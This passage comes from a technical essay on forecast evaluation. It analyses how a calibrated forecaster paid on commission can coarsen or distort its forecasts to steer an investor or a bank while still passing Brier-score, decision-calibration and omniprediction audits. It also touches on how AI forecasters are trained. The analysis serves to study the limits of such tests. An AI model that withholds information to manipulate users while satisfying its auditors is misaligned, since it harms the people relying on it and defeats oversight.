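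A minimum sharpness requirement can protect the user. In the main example, where the conditionals are 0.2 and 0.8, moving one weak proposal to 0.6 requires moving two strong ones there as well, which adds 0.16 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.24 to the total Brier score. If the user demands an average score of at most 0.17, the forecaster can do this for only one weak proposal in every 24 proposals. The user then acts on 54% of the proposals and gets a payoff of 0.42, compared with 0.5 under truthful forecasts. The requirement works well here because strong and weak proposals are far apart, so merging them raises the Brier score a lot.

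### Coming close to the maximum

When the true conditionals are close together, merging them barely worsens the forecaster's score. Suppose half the proposals have a true conditional of 0.5 and half have 0.7. Truthful forecasts score 0.23, and the user funds the better half for an average payoff of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0.6 for everything, it scores 0.24, and the user funds every proposal for an average payoff of 0.

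The forecaster has doubled its commission and eliminated the user's gain from its advice, while worsening its Brier score by 0.01. Moving the conditional probabilities closer to 0.6 reduces this Brier penalty much faster than it reduces the user's loss.

| True conditionals | Excess score from announcing 0.6 | User's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
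| 0.59 and 0.61 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |

The loss is proportional to the square root of the excess score, and a limit of this form holds in general. To derive it, suppose a proposal has true conditional probability p and forecast f. The user does worse than if they had heard p only when p and f are on opposite sides of 0.6.

- If f is at least 0.6 and p is below it, he acts when he should decline and loses 3 − 5p = 5(0.6 − p), which is at most 5(f − p).
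- If f is below 0.6 and p is above it, he declines when he should act and loses 5p − 3 = 5(p − 0.6), which is at most 5(p − f).

So his loss on any proposal is at most 5 times the distance between f and p. The average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance, which is the excess score. Therefore

average loss ≤ 5 × √(excess score).

This limit holds whether or not the forecaster is calibrated, and a miscalibrated forecaster can reach it. For example, if every proposal has a true conditional probability of 0.55 and the forecaster always announces 0.6, the excess score is 0.0025 and the user loses 0.25.

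Exact calibration halves the limit on the user's loss, reducing the factor of 5 to 2.5. When the forecast is 0.6 or more, the user can lose only in cases whose true conditional probability is below the forecast. Calibration makes the total distance below each forecast equal to the total distance above it, so these cases account for half of the combined distance. When the forecast is under 0.6, only cases whose true conditional probability is above the forecast can cause a loss, and they also account for half. The examples in the table reach the new limit. To be sure of losing no more than 0.05 per proposal, the user would need a calibrated forecaster whose score is within 0.0004 of the best attainable.

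A user can lose a lot even when the excess score is small, because the Brier score averages over users with different thresholds. Suppose there is one user for every threshold t between 0 and 1. A user who acts gains 1 − t if the outcome occurs and loses t if it doesn't, so acting is worth p − t to him when the outcome has probability p. If the forecast is f, only users with thresholds between f and p choose wrongly, and each of them loses |p − t|. These losses add up to (p − f)²/2 over all thresholds, so the excess score is twice the average loss over all users.

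When the forecaster announces 0.6 instead of 0.5 and 0.7, only users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 lose anything, and a user whose threshold is 0.6 loses ten times the average. In the three-way example, merging the top two kinds of proposal hurts users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, while merging the bottom two hurts those between 0.2 and 0.5. The two options tie because the same calculation gives equal total losses.

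### What score was attainable?

So far, the user has known the best attainable score, but in practice he usually doesn't. In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) state the goal as maximizing sharpness, subject to calibration, "on the basis of the available information set". But Pohle remarks that outsiders usually struggle to reconstruct exactly what a forecaster knew.

A score of 0.22 in the main example could come from the forecaster that coarsens or from an honest one that can't separate the strong proposals from half of the weak ones and so assigns each of them a probability of 0.6. If the proposals are independent, the two forecasters produce any given record of forecasts and outcomes with the same probability, so users can't distinguish them with any statistic computed from the record. A test that uses only the record and passes every honest forecaster, however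 poorly informed, must also pass the one that coarsens.

Jain and Perchet end their paper by asking which tests would make truthful forecasting optimal. By this argument, such a test must either fail some honest forecasters or use something besides the forecasts and outcomes.

Setting the standard from what another honest forecaster achieved doesn't solve the problem either, if the new forecaster knows more. Suppose the user is used to truthful forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, and requires a score of 0.16. A forecaster that knows every outcome in advance could score 0. Out of 300 proposals, half of which will succeed, it can instead give these forecasts:

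| Forecast | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 |

The forecasts are calibrated and score exactly 0.16. The user funds 230 proposals, or 77%, and makes 0.2 per proposal, compared with the 0.5 he made from the less informed forecaster with the same score. The better informed forecaster knows enough to beat the required score, but it gives up the extra accuracy to persuade him.

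The outcomes sometimes show that a better score was possible. In Foster and Hart's first example, it rains each day with a 50% chance, independently of other days, and no forecaster can expect to score better than 1/4 in the long run. In their second, rain nearly always comes in spells of exactly two days, so anyone who notices this can predict the second wet day and the dry day after it with about 90% confidence. A forecaster that didn't use such a pattern would be either withholding information or forecasting poorly. But finding no pattern doesn't show that the forecaster has no private information.

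Users can't recover the lost resolution by correcting the forecasts, either. Foster and Hart prove that "calibeating", which replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event observed so far when that forecast was given, improves the long-run Brier score by at least the calibration error. But a forecaster that only coarsens its forecasts has zero calibration error, so the guaranteed improvement is zero.

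Pohle's study of economic forecasts shows how hard it is to interpret low resolution. The average forecasts of inflation and growth in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters showed no sign of miscalibration, but they were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, and Pohle traced the drop to a lack of resolution. They still clearly beat simple models that extrapolate each series from its own past, which Pohle took as a hint that inflation and growth are inherently hard to predict. The Bank of England's growth forecasts, by contrast, sometimes did worse than such a model.

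Nothing in these results suggests that anyone coarsened their forecasts on purpose. They do show that when a model beats a forecaster, a better score was attainable, at least for someone with the model's data. But a forecaster who beats the model may still have known more than the forecasts revealed. Better benchmarks, such as rival forecasters, can raise the standard but have the same limitation.

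### Rewarding sharpness and testing for it

The user can reward a forecaster for a better Brier score without knowing whether the best possible score is, say, 0.16 or 0.22. Suppose the forecaster in the main example must stay calibrated, receives 1 whenever the user acts, and incurs a penalty of k times its Brier score. Moving a weak proposal's forecast to 0.6 gains it 1 but adds 0.24k to its penalty, so it reports truthfully once k is above about 4.2.

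The user needs to know how large k must be, which depends on the proposals. With conditionals of 0.5 and 0.7, forecasting 0.6 for a weaker proposal means also forecasting 0.6 for a stronger one. This adds 0.02 to the total score, so k must be above 50 to prevent it. No single k is enough for every pair of conditionals, but a large k always limits the user's loss. The forecaster could report the truth instead, so it coarsens only if the extra commission covers the penalty. The extra commission is at most 1 per proposal, so the excess score is at most 1/k and the user loses at most 2.5/√k. A k of 2,500 keeps the loss to at most 0.05.

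Jain and Perchet's financial platform already receives a reward for sharpness, because its reputation term averages to the resolution of its forecasts when they are calibrated. They note that the platform's forecasts become more precise as it puts more weight on reputation. By their formulas, it forecasts 50% every day if the reputation term has less than 8 times the weight of the engagement term, and it forecasts truthfully only when the ratio is at least about 27.6. A reward for sharpness can therefore have no effect until it is fairly large.

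DeGroot and Fienberg saw little reason to think a forecaster would want to maximize its overall score, but someone who trains a statistical model can choose what it optimizes. If the only objective is a strictly proper score, every improvement in the score brings the forecasts closer, on average, to the true conditional probabilities, and no other payoff rewards moving them towards a user's threshold. Whether real AI systems are trained this way is a separate question.

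Such a model will still fall short of the best score because its data and capacity are limited. But an excess score of 0.01 that is unrelated to the user's threshold does much less harm than the same excess from a forecaster that targets his threshold. For someone with the investor's stakes and a threshold drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected loss is 0.025 per proposal, while the forecaster that merged 0.5 and 0.7 cost the investor 0.25. A user who receives a finished model and measures its score gets the same number in both cases. He would learn more about his likely loss from knowing what the model was trained to do than from seeing a slightly better score.

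## Does decision calibration stop it?

Forecasts can have a good Brier score and still cause one user a large loss, because the score averages over users with every possible threshold. Decision calibration tests forecasts on the decisions of particular users. A forecaster can pass this test too and still get the investor in the main example to fund 75% of the proposals.

### A test for particular users

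*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sells one forecasting model to many hospitals. The model uses a photograph of a skin lesion to estimate the probability of each of several diseases, and the hospital decides whether to treat. Hospitals have different costs, which the company doesn't know when it trains the model.

The company publishes a list of payoff functions, one for each kind of user it wants to serve. Given a forecast F, a user takes the action a(F) that would be best if F were right. To estimate what his decisions will earn, he can imagine an outcome Ŷ that occurs with probability F. The forecasts are decision calibrated for the list if his estimate is right on average,

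E[u(a(F), Ŷ)] = E[u(a(F), Y)],

for every payoff function u on the list, combined with the decision rule a of every user on the list who has the same actions to choose from.

Each user therefore knows in advance what he will earn on average. He also can't do better by copying the decision rule a′ of another user on the list, because

E[u(a(F), Y)] = E[u(a(F), Ŷ)] ≥ E[u(a′(F), Ŷ)] = E[u(a′(F), Y)].

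The two equalities are the definition, and the inequality holds because a is his best rule if the forecasts are right.

Decision calibration guarantees little when the list of users is short. Suppose the investor is the only user, every proposal is strong, and the forecaster says 0.5 every time. The investor declines them all and earns 0, as he expected, so the forecasts satisfy the definition. But he would have earned 1 on each proposal by investing.

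Zhao and colleagues avoid this by listing every payoff function with up to K actions. They show that forecasts then pass exactly when they are unbiased within each group of cases in which a user takes a given action. Later papers impose this directly on each user on the list:

E[(Y − F) · 1{a(F) = a}] = 0 for every action a,

where 1{…} is 1 when the user takes action a and 0 otherwise. This is what "decision calibration" means from here on. It rules out swap regret, because the average forecast in each group is right and so correctly predicts what any other action would have earned there.

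### Why the coarse forecasts pass

The investor funds every proposal forecast at 0.6 and declines every one at 0.2. Both coarse forecasts match the proposals' success rates, so they are decision calibrated for him. He can correctly work out from the forecasts that he will make nothing.

A calibrated forecaster passes the decision calibration test for any list of users. A user always responds to the same forecast with the same action, so the cases in which he takes a given action are all the cases that received certain forecasts. Each of those forecasts is right on average, so they are also right on average across the group. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues prove that forecasts are fully calibrated if they are decision calibrated for every possible payoff function.

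A forecaster that always predicts the base rate also passes. Zhao and colleagues point this out and treat sharpness, measured by squared error, as a separate requirement. Their method for repairing a model's forecasts finds the set of action groups with the largest total bias, shifts the forecasts in each group by the average error there, and repeats until no large bias remains. Apart from a small allowance for limited data, this never increases the squared error. But the method finds no bias in the coarse forecasts, so it returns them unchanged.

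When the investor is the only user, decision calibration allows exactly as much steering as full calibration. Given any forecasts that are decision calibrated for him, we can replace all those at which he invests with their average, and do the same for those at which he declines. The new forecasts are fully calibrated, and he makes the same decisions as before. So the most the forecaster can get him to fund is still 75%.

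### A user outside the list

Suppose a bank reads the same forecasts. It gains 1 if it lends to a proposal that succeeds and loses 9 if the proposal fails, so lending at a forecast of p has an expected value of 10p − 9, and the bank lends when p is 0.9 or above. No proposal has a true conditional probability of success above 0.8, so the bank would never lend if the forecasts were calibrated.

The list contains only the investor. The forecaster announces 1.0 for half of the strong proposals, 0.6 for the other half and 0.2 for the weak ones. The investor funds all the strong proposals. The average forecast for them is 0.8 and 80% of them succeed, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for him. But the bank lends to the 25 proposals in 100 with a forecast of 1.0 and loses an average of 1 on each, or 0.25 per proposal across all 100.

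If the forecaster also earns a commission of 1 on each loan, it can do better still. The table compares its options for 100 proposals. Every option is decision calibrated for the investor.

| Forecasts for strong / weak proposals | Fully calibrated? | Investor's payoff | Bank's payoff | Total commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 / half 0.6, half 0.2 | yes | 0 | 0 | 75 |
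| half 1.0, half 0.6 / 0.2 | no | 0.5 | −0.25 | 75 |
| two thirds 0.9, one third 0.6 / 0.2 | no | 0.5 | −0.33 | 83 |

Announcing a strong proposal at 0.6 understates it by 0.2, which lets the forecaster overstate other proposals that the investor funds. Announcing 0.6 for a weak proposal uses up 0.4 of this understatement and gains a commission from the investor, while raising a strong proposal from 0.6 to 0.9 uses up 0.3 and gains a commission from the bank. The forecaster therefore does best by leaving the investor with his full 0.5 and misleading the bank.

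Adding the bank to the list protects it, because the proposals it lends to would then have to succeed at least 90% of the time, and no group of proposals does. But the forecaster's best option is then to issue the coarse forecasts, which earn it 75 commissions, so the investor's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

One could try to protect every decision-maker by requiring step calibration, which *Panprediction* (2025) discusses. For every threshold t, the average forecast must match the success rate among all cases with forecasts of at most t. The forecasts of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 fail at t = 0.6, because the 75 proposals with forecasts up to 0.6 have an average forecast of 33% and a success rate of 40%. For a yes/no outcome, exact step calibration is the same as full calibration, since subtracting one threshold's cases from another's isolates each forecast. The approximate version can need less data.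 Step calibration would protect the bank, but it would not rule out the coarse forecasts, which satisfy it.

The bank can also protect itself if it knows who is on the list. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who knows only which tests the forecasts have passed and wants the highest payoff he can guarantee in the worst case. If he knows only that the forecasts are right on average within certain ranges, he should treat every forecast in a range as the average for that range. The bank knows that forecasts of 0.6 and above are right on average, and it can see that they average 0.8. It should therefore read "1.0" as 0.8 and not lend.

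In their experiments, playing safe lowered the payoff only slightly. They trained a network to forecast daily bike rentals and used a similar worst-case rule, based on a weaker condition that such training roughly guarantees. On ordinary data, the rule earned 0.463, compared with 0.474 for trusting the forecasts. When they changed the outcomes to hurt a trusting user as much as the condition allowed, the rule earned 0.412, compared with 0.393 for trusting the forecasts.

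### Steering as the objective

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, study a forecaster that tries to maximize its own payoff while keeping its decision calibration error at or below γ. It sees the details of each case and learns from past data how they relate to outcomes. Their examples are benign, such as an agency that forecasts growing conditions so that farmers plant a variety of crops, but the method works just as well for a forecaster paid on commission.

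Their algorithm is a game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor holds a penalty weight for each way the forecasts could be biased, either too high or too low for a given user and action. With one investor who can fund or decline, there are four weights. In each round, the learner picks the forecasting rule that gives the forecaster the highest payoff after penalties, and the auditor shifts weight towards that rule's biases. The final forecaster draws at random from the rules the learner picked.

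Suppose the learner in the main example announces 0.6 for every proposal. Only half of the proposals succeed, so the auditor raises the penalty for forecasts that are too high when the investor funds. At a weight of 2.5, the penalty cancels the commission on a weak proposal announced at 0.6, as in Guo and Shmaya's model. Around that weight, the learner switches between announcing 0.6 and 0.2 for weak proposals. Over many rounds it announces 0.6 for about half of them, so the game arrives at the coarse forecasts.

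In general, suppose there are N users with m actions each, forecasts contain d numbers, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. Let H be the finite set of rules the learner can pick from. Tang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of log(Nmd)/ε⁴ rounds and log(|H|Nmd/δ)/ε⁴ past cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the forecaster's payoff is then within ε of the best that any mixture of rules in H can achieve at error γ, and its own error is at most γ + ε. Halving ε takes about 16 times as many rounds and past cases. Both bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of users, and the number of different kinds of case doesn't appear in either bound.

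Each user's swap regret is at most 2mL(γ + ε), where L measures how strongly his payoff depends on the outcome. For the investor, the bound is 20 times the error in his original units. Like the earlier regret bounds, it doesn't cover what he loses compared with the truth.

For a single user, Tang and colleagues also show that their forecaster does as well, to within ε, as a sender in the standard persuasion model, where both sides know the full distribution of cases and outcomes. Their forecaster has only a limited sample of past cases, and the user knows nothing about the distribution. Their argument uses the two facts already shown for the investor, that merging forecasts by action makes decision-calibrated forecasts fully calibrated and that calibrated forecasts correspond to signals.

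The forecaster matches only a sender restricted to signals that rules in H can produce. If H contained only constant forecasts, both the forecaster and this sender would do badly. The restriction hardly matters in small problems. For a yes/no outcome with one user and finitely many kinds of case, Tang and colleagues show that a finite set of rules is enough, and these rules need to use only a fine grid of forecasts, the user's thresholds and the true conditionals.

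### Several users at once

When there are several users, Tang and colleagues guarantee each one low swap regret and show that none could gain much by acting on another's payoffs. The forecaster still comes within ε of the best decision-calibrated forecasts in its class. They don't compare the forecaster with a Bayesian sender because the standard persuasion model has only one receiver.

If the outcome is yes or no and everyone who acts on the forecasts is on the list, the forecaster can achieve no more under decision calibration than under full calibration. Each user's decisions divide the scale from 0 to 1 at a few thresholds. If forecasts are unbiased for every action of every user, they are also unbiased between any two neighbouring thresholds, even if the two thresholds belong to different users. Replacing the forecasts between neighbouring thresholds with their average then gives calibrated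 forecasts without changing anyone's decision.

The argument fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. A forecast is then a list of probabilities, and the boundaries between two users' actions can cross, dividing the possible forecasts into four regions. The forecasts could overstate an outcome's probability in two opposite regions and understate it in the other two, yet be right on average for each action of each user. Merging the forecasts that lead one user to the same action would then change what the other user does. So decision calibration may let the forecaster steer several users more than full calibration would, and the theorem doesn't determine how much more.

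### What decision calibration is good for

Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration because full calibration takes too much data when there are many possible outcomes. With seven skin conditions and probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible forecasts, and checking full calibration requires enough cases at every forecast the model uses. A hospital that only decides whether to treat needs the forecasts to be right on average in two groups, the patients it treats and the patients it doesn't.

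"Calibrating Predictions to Decisions" tested its repair method on a network that classified about 90% of skin images correctly. A hospital relying on the network's original probabilities would usually have lost much more than it expected. After the repair, the expected and actual losses almost matched. In a test with 500 random loss functions and three actions, about five rounds of corrections were enough. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, because the method couldn't add much information about which patients were ill.

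Zhao and colleagues prove that their method needs a manageable number of samples, but it can still take a lot of computing because it has to search for the worst bias at each step. They approximate this search. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when users have only two actions, and proposes other conditions.

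A user on the list also has a stronger reason than low swap regret to trust the forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues point out that no swap regret doesn't rule out a better way of using the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster rates 200 proposals, announcing 0.6 for all 100 strong ones, 1.0 for 25 weak ones and 0.2 for the other 75 weak ones. The investor funds 125 proposals with an average forecast of 68%, and 68% of them succeed, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for him. He makes 0.25 per proposal and can't gain by swapping actions, but he would make 0.5 if he declined the proposals forecast at 1.0.

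He could discover this by checking the success rate at each forecast. But Kiyani and colleagues prove that if he knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated for him, no other rule guarantees him more than taking them at face value. Decision calibration ensures that he earns 0.25 here by trusting the forecasts, whether or not each of them is right. If each of them is right, no other rule can earn more than that, so no other rule can guarantee more.

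This guarantee takes the forecasts as given, so it can't show whether better ones were possible. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather forecasts, defines a good forecast as one that gives users a small gap between expected and actual costs, and low actual costs. The coarse forecasts achieve only the first, but the investor can see before any outcome arrives that the advice is worth nothing to him and that he shouldn't pay for it.

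## Does omniprediction stop it?

Decision calibration compares a user's results only with what he could have earned by using the same forecasts differently, so a forecaster can pass even if the forecasts are useless to the user. Omniprediction compares the user's results with those of decision rules that look at the cases themselves, and the forecaster fails if one of these rules would have earned the user more.

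### One forecast for many losses

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, wanted a single forecast that could serve different decisions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. In their example, a model estimates whether a patient has an infectious disease. One person uses the estimate to decide whether she may go for a walk, and another uses it to decide whether she may work in a nursing home. The usual method would train a separate model for each decision, because a mistake does far more harm in the nursing home.

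Their definition needs a list of users and a list of rules to compare them with. The loss family L represents the users. Each loss function ℓ(y, t) in it gives one user's cost when he takes action t and the outcome is y. The benchmark class C contains the rules. Each rule c looks at the features X of a case, such as a patient's age and test results, and picks an action c(X). A forecast f is an omnipredictor, up to an error δ, if every ℓ in L has a function k such that

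E[ℓ(Y, k(f(X)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(Y, c(X))] + δ.

The function k takes only the forecast as input and returns an action. In their results, k essentially treats the forecast as the true probability, so the investor funds whenever the forecast is at least 0.6. Acting on the forecasts this way must earn him at most δ less than the best rule in the class would have.

Each user's benchmark is the rule that is best for him, but all users get the same forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, in which the outcome has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best straight line between cases to act on and cases to decline has a different slope for each ratio of costs. Users with different ratios therefore need different linear rules, but they can all use the same forecast.

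The loss family determines which distinctions the forecast has to preserve. Take the three equally common kinds of proposal from the section on sharpness, with true conditional probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Merging the bottom two doesn't hurt the investor, so if he is the only user in the family, the forecaster may merge them whatever the benchmark class. A user who acts on forecasts of 0.4 or higher would do worse after the merger, so adding him to the family can rule it out.

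The benchmark class determines how much information the forecasts must give users. If the class contains every possible rule and the family contains every user, only the true conditionals satisfy omniprediction with no error. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) bounds the harm from other forecasts. Let D be the average distance between the forecasts and the true conditionals. Among users with losses between 0 and 1, the user harmed most loses at least D²/210 and at most 2D more than with the true conditionals.

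### Why multicalibration is enough

Gopalan and colleagues obtained omnipredictors from multicalibration, a condition that computer scientists had introduced in 2018 to make predictions fair to many groups at once. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, illustrates it with a hospital's risk score. Among all patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% may have the bad outcome, even though the score is too low for older patients and too high for those from a particular clinic. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If g(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition is

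E[g(X)(Y − F) | F = q] = 0 for every group g and every forecast q.

Gopalan and colleagues extend this to rules that output a number instead of selecting a group. Suppose the investor can put any fraction t of his usual stake into a proposal, and a rule c(X) in the benchmark class sets t. Multicalibration then requires c(X) to be uncorrelated with the outcome among the cases that receive the same forecast. They prove in three steps that the rule can't beat the forecast among the cases with forecast q.

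1. Replace the rule's stakes on the proposals that succeed by their average, and do the same for those that fail. If the loss is convex in the stake, this can only help the rule.
2. The two averages are equal, because the rule's stake is uncorrelated with success among these cases. The rule therefore does no better than one fixed stake on every case with forecast q.
3. The best fixed stake when a fraction q of the cases succeed is k(q), which is what the user already chooses.

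Summing over all forecasts gives the omniprediction inequality. If the forecasts are only approximately multicalibrated, step 2 adds a small error, as long as the loss doesn't change too sharply with the stake.

### Calibration plus multiaccuracy

A weaker condition also works. Forecasts are multiaccurate if they are right on average within each group, without a separate check at each forecast:

E[g(X)(Y − F)] = 0 for every group g.

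The relevant groups here are the cases in which a given benchmark rule takes a given action. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, give a short proof that calibration and multiaccuracy together imply omniprediction. It has the same form as the argument in the section on decision calibration, with a benchmark rule c(X) in place of another user's rule a′(F). Ŷ is again an imagined outcome that occurs with probability F:

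E[u(a(F), Y)] = E[u(a(F), Ŷ)] ≥ E[u(c(X), Ŷ)] = E[u(c(X), Y)].

The left-hand equality follows from calibration, and the inequality holds for the same reason as before. The right-hand equality follows from multiaccuracy, which means here that the forecasts are right on average over the cases in which c takes each action. The proof doesn't require convex losses. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and calibration and multiaccuracy hold up to errors ε₁ and ε₂, the user falls short of the best rule by at most ε₁ + ε₂.

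A forecaster could weaken the other user's rule a′(F) by revealing less, because that rule depended only on the forecast. The rule c(X) depends on the case itself, so revealing less does not weaken it. Omniprediction therefore sets a minimum on how informative the forecasts must be, whereas a constant forecast of the base rate satisfies both calibration and decision calibration.

Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is enough on its own. The coarse forecasts in the main example are calibrated, but they average 0.6 on strong proposals, 80% of which succeed. Dwork and colleagues give an example for multiaccuracy, in which a forecaster announces 0 for half of a set of fair coin tosses and 1 for the other half. The forecasts average 0.5, which is correct for the whole population, but an investor who took them at face value would fund every proposal given a 1 and lose 0.5 on each.

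### The investor against three benchmark classes

The investor's gain from omniprediction depends on which information the benchmark rules can use. In each row of the table, the forecaster is calibrated and gets the investor to fund as many proposals as zero-error omniprediction allows.

| What the benchmark rules see | Payoff of the best rule | Share of proposals he funds | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
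| Nothing | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| A judgement that is right 3/4 of the time | 0.125 | 68.75% | 0.125 |
| Whether the proposal is strong or weak | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

If the rules use no information about the proposals, the only options are to fund every proposal, which earns him −0.5 each, or to decline them all, which earns him 0. The coarse forecasts also earn him 0, so they pass. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes U-calibration, which compares users with the best fixed action, as this special case of omniprediction.

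If the rules can depend on whether a proposal is strong, one of them funds exactly the strong proposals and earns 0.5. The coarse forecasts now fall short of that by the full 0.5. The investor loses 2 on average on each weak proposal the forecaster gets him to fund, so an allowed error of 0.05 lets the forecaster add only 2.5 weak proposals per 100.

For the middle row, the rules see only the investor's own judgement of each proposal, which earns him 0.125 if he funds whatever looks strong. Now let the forecaster see his judgement too, and require it to be calibrated both among the proposals that look strong to him and among those that look weak. It can give these forecasts to 100 proposals:

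| How they look to him | Forecast | Strong | Weak | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.65 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 65% |
| Weak | 0.6 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 60% |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0 | 31.25 | 20% |

He funds the 50 proposals at 0.65, which earn him 0.125 per proposal overall, and the 18.75 at 0.6, on which he breaks even. He earns the same as he would have by using his own judgement without the forecaster.

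Within each group, the forecaster faces the original persuasion problem with a new base rate. Strong-looking proposals have a base rate above the funder's threshold, so the forecaster reveals nothing more about them and he funds them all. Weak-looking proposals have a base rate of 0.35, where the height of the string from the second section gives the share he funds, (0.35 − 0.2)/0.4 = 37.5%. Averaging 100% and 37.5% gives the 68.75%.

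Multicalibration spares him from having to combine the forecasts with his own judgement, since each forecast is already right for proposals that look like this one. But he would have made 0.25 by correctly combining the original coarse forecasts with his judgement. A forecaster that sees his judgement can be multicalibrated and still leave him with half that.

### What the forecaster knows beyond the class

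The same reasoning applies to any benchmark class that sorts cases into separate groups. The forecaster has to respect each group's success rate, but it can still coarsen any information it has beyond the class by merging cases within a group in any way that stays calibrated.

A forecaster that knows much more than its auditors can withhold a lot. Suppose the auditors can only tell strong proposals from weak ones, but the forecaster knows every outcome in advance. Of 300 proposals, it announces 0.8 for all 150 strong ones. It announces 0.6 for the 30 weak ones that will succeed and 20 weak ones that will fail, and 0 for the other 100. These forecasts are calibrated within both groups. The investor funds two thirds of the proposals and makes 0.5 on average, but he would make 1 if the forecaster were truthful. Omniprediction still serves him better here than a Brier score requirement. He made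 only 0.2 when he required this forecaster to match the Brier score of truthful forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2.

The guaranteed amount is also what the auditors could have earned without the forecaster if they had enough past cases to find the best rule themselves. Users consult a better-informed forecaster for knowledge they lack, and omniprediction doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from that knowledge. The guarantee is still useful to someone who has neither the data nor the skill to train a rule.

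Weak auditors also don't always get a partial guarantee. If the investor's judgement is right in a share r of cases, his best rule earns 1.5r − 1 when r is above two thirds, and nothing otherwise. At 90% accuracy, the guarantee is 0.35 and the forecaster gets him to fund 57.5% of the proposals. At 65% accuracy, the guarantee is 0 and he funds 75%, the same as if he had no judgement.

If the forecaster can't see or predict the judgement that defines the groups, the only calibrated forecasts that are also right within both groups are the truthful ones. Whenever the forecaster gives strong and weak proposals the same forecast, the ones that look strong to the investor succeed more often than the ones that look weak. With the original coarse forecasts, the success rates at 0.6 are 71% and 44%. Omniprediction alone still lets the forecaster announce about 0.64 for all the strong proposals and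 a random 37.5% of the weak ones, which earns the investor exactly his guaranteed 0.125, but these forecasts aren't multicalibrated.

This works even when his judgement is too poor to earn him anything. If it is right 55% of the time, the two success rates are about 63% and 57%, and around 700 outcomes in each group would make that difference twice its standard error. So auditors with less information than the forecaster can still catch it if they test it on something it can't predict that is related to what it hides. There are few such tests when the forecaster has nearly all the information its auditors have, and more.

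Passing the audit also doesn't show that the forecaster knew anything beyond the class. Garg and colleagues give methods that achieve omniprediction even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. These methods learn from the features and past outcomes, as an auditor could, and need no knowledge of the process behind the outcomes. Garg and colleagues also cite Dawid's result for the opposite extreme, where forecasters are calibrated on every subsequence of cases that a computer could pick out. Any two such forecasters must agree in all but finitely many cases, but no real audit could run that many checks.

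### What richer classes cost

Auditors want the benchmark class to be as rich as possible, and recent work has greatly reduced the data this requires. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, report that an earlier method needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ past cases to reach an error of ε, while minimizing a single loss takes about 1/ε². For an error of 5%, ignoring other factors, that is about 10 trillion cases compared with 400. Their method achieves omniprediction with close to the number of cases needed for a single loss. It still needs more data when the benchmark class is more complex, as minimizing a single loss would.

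These omniprediction methods need less data because they weaken calibration. A user with two actions cares only whether the forecast is above or below a threshold, so the methods require forecasts to be unbiased above and below every threshold, rather than at each exact value. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that requiring full calibration together with multiaccuracy takes more data. With n past cases, the error can't in general fall faster than n^(−2/5), even for a single simple test function, while the error of omniprediction can fall like n^(−1/2). Calibration is easier to check with few distinct forecasts, because each then covers more cases, but multiaccuracy needs forecasts that vary with the features.

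Multicalibration needs even more data. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a method that needs about 1/ε³ cases for an error of ε, which matches a known lower limit. At an error of 5%, that is about 8,000 cases. This requirement depends on the number of groups only through logarithms, so going from a thousand groups to a million takes little extra data. But the method goes through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees.

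Okoroafor's method avoids listing every rule in the class by calling a routine that finds the rule that best fits given data. The richness of a class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that its rules can divide into yes and no in every possible way. For an error of ε, his method needs about d/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for methods that can list the class. If d is 400 and ε is 5%, the formulas give 3.2 million cases and about 170,000. He proves that over a wide range of d, no method that makes a reasonable number of calls to such a routine can do much better.

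With no restriction on the benchmark class, the amount of data required becomes prohibitive. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classical result for true conditionals that vary smoothly with k features, where the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/(k+2)). At that rate, with ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Restricting the class avoids this, but the forecaster may then use patterns that the class can't express. More data also only lets auditors use more complicated rules on the features they record, and doesn't reveal features that only the forecaster sees.

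### Coin tosses and audits

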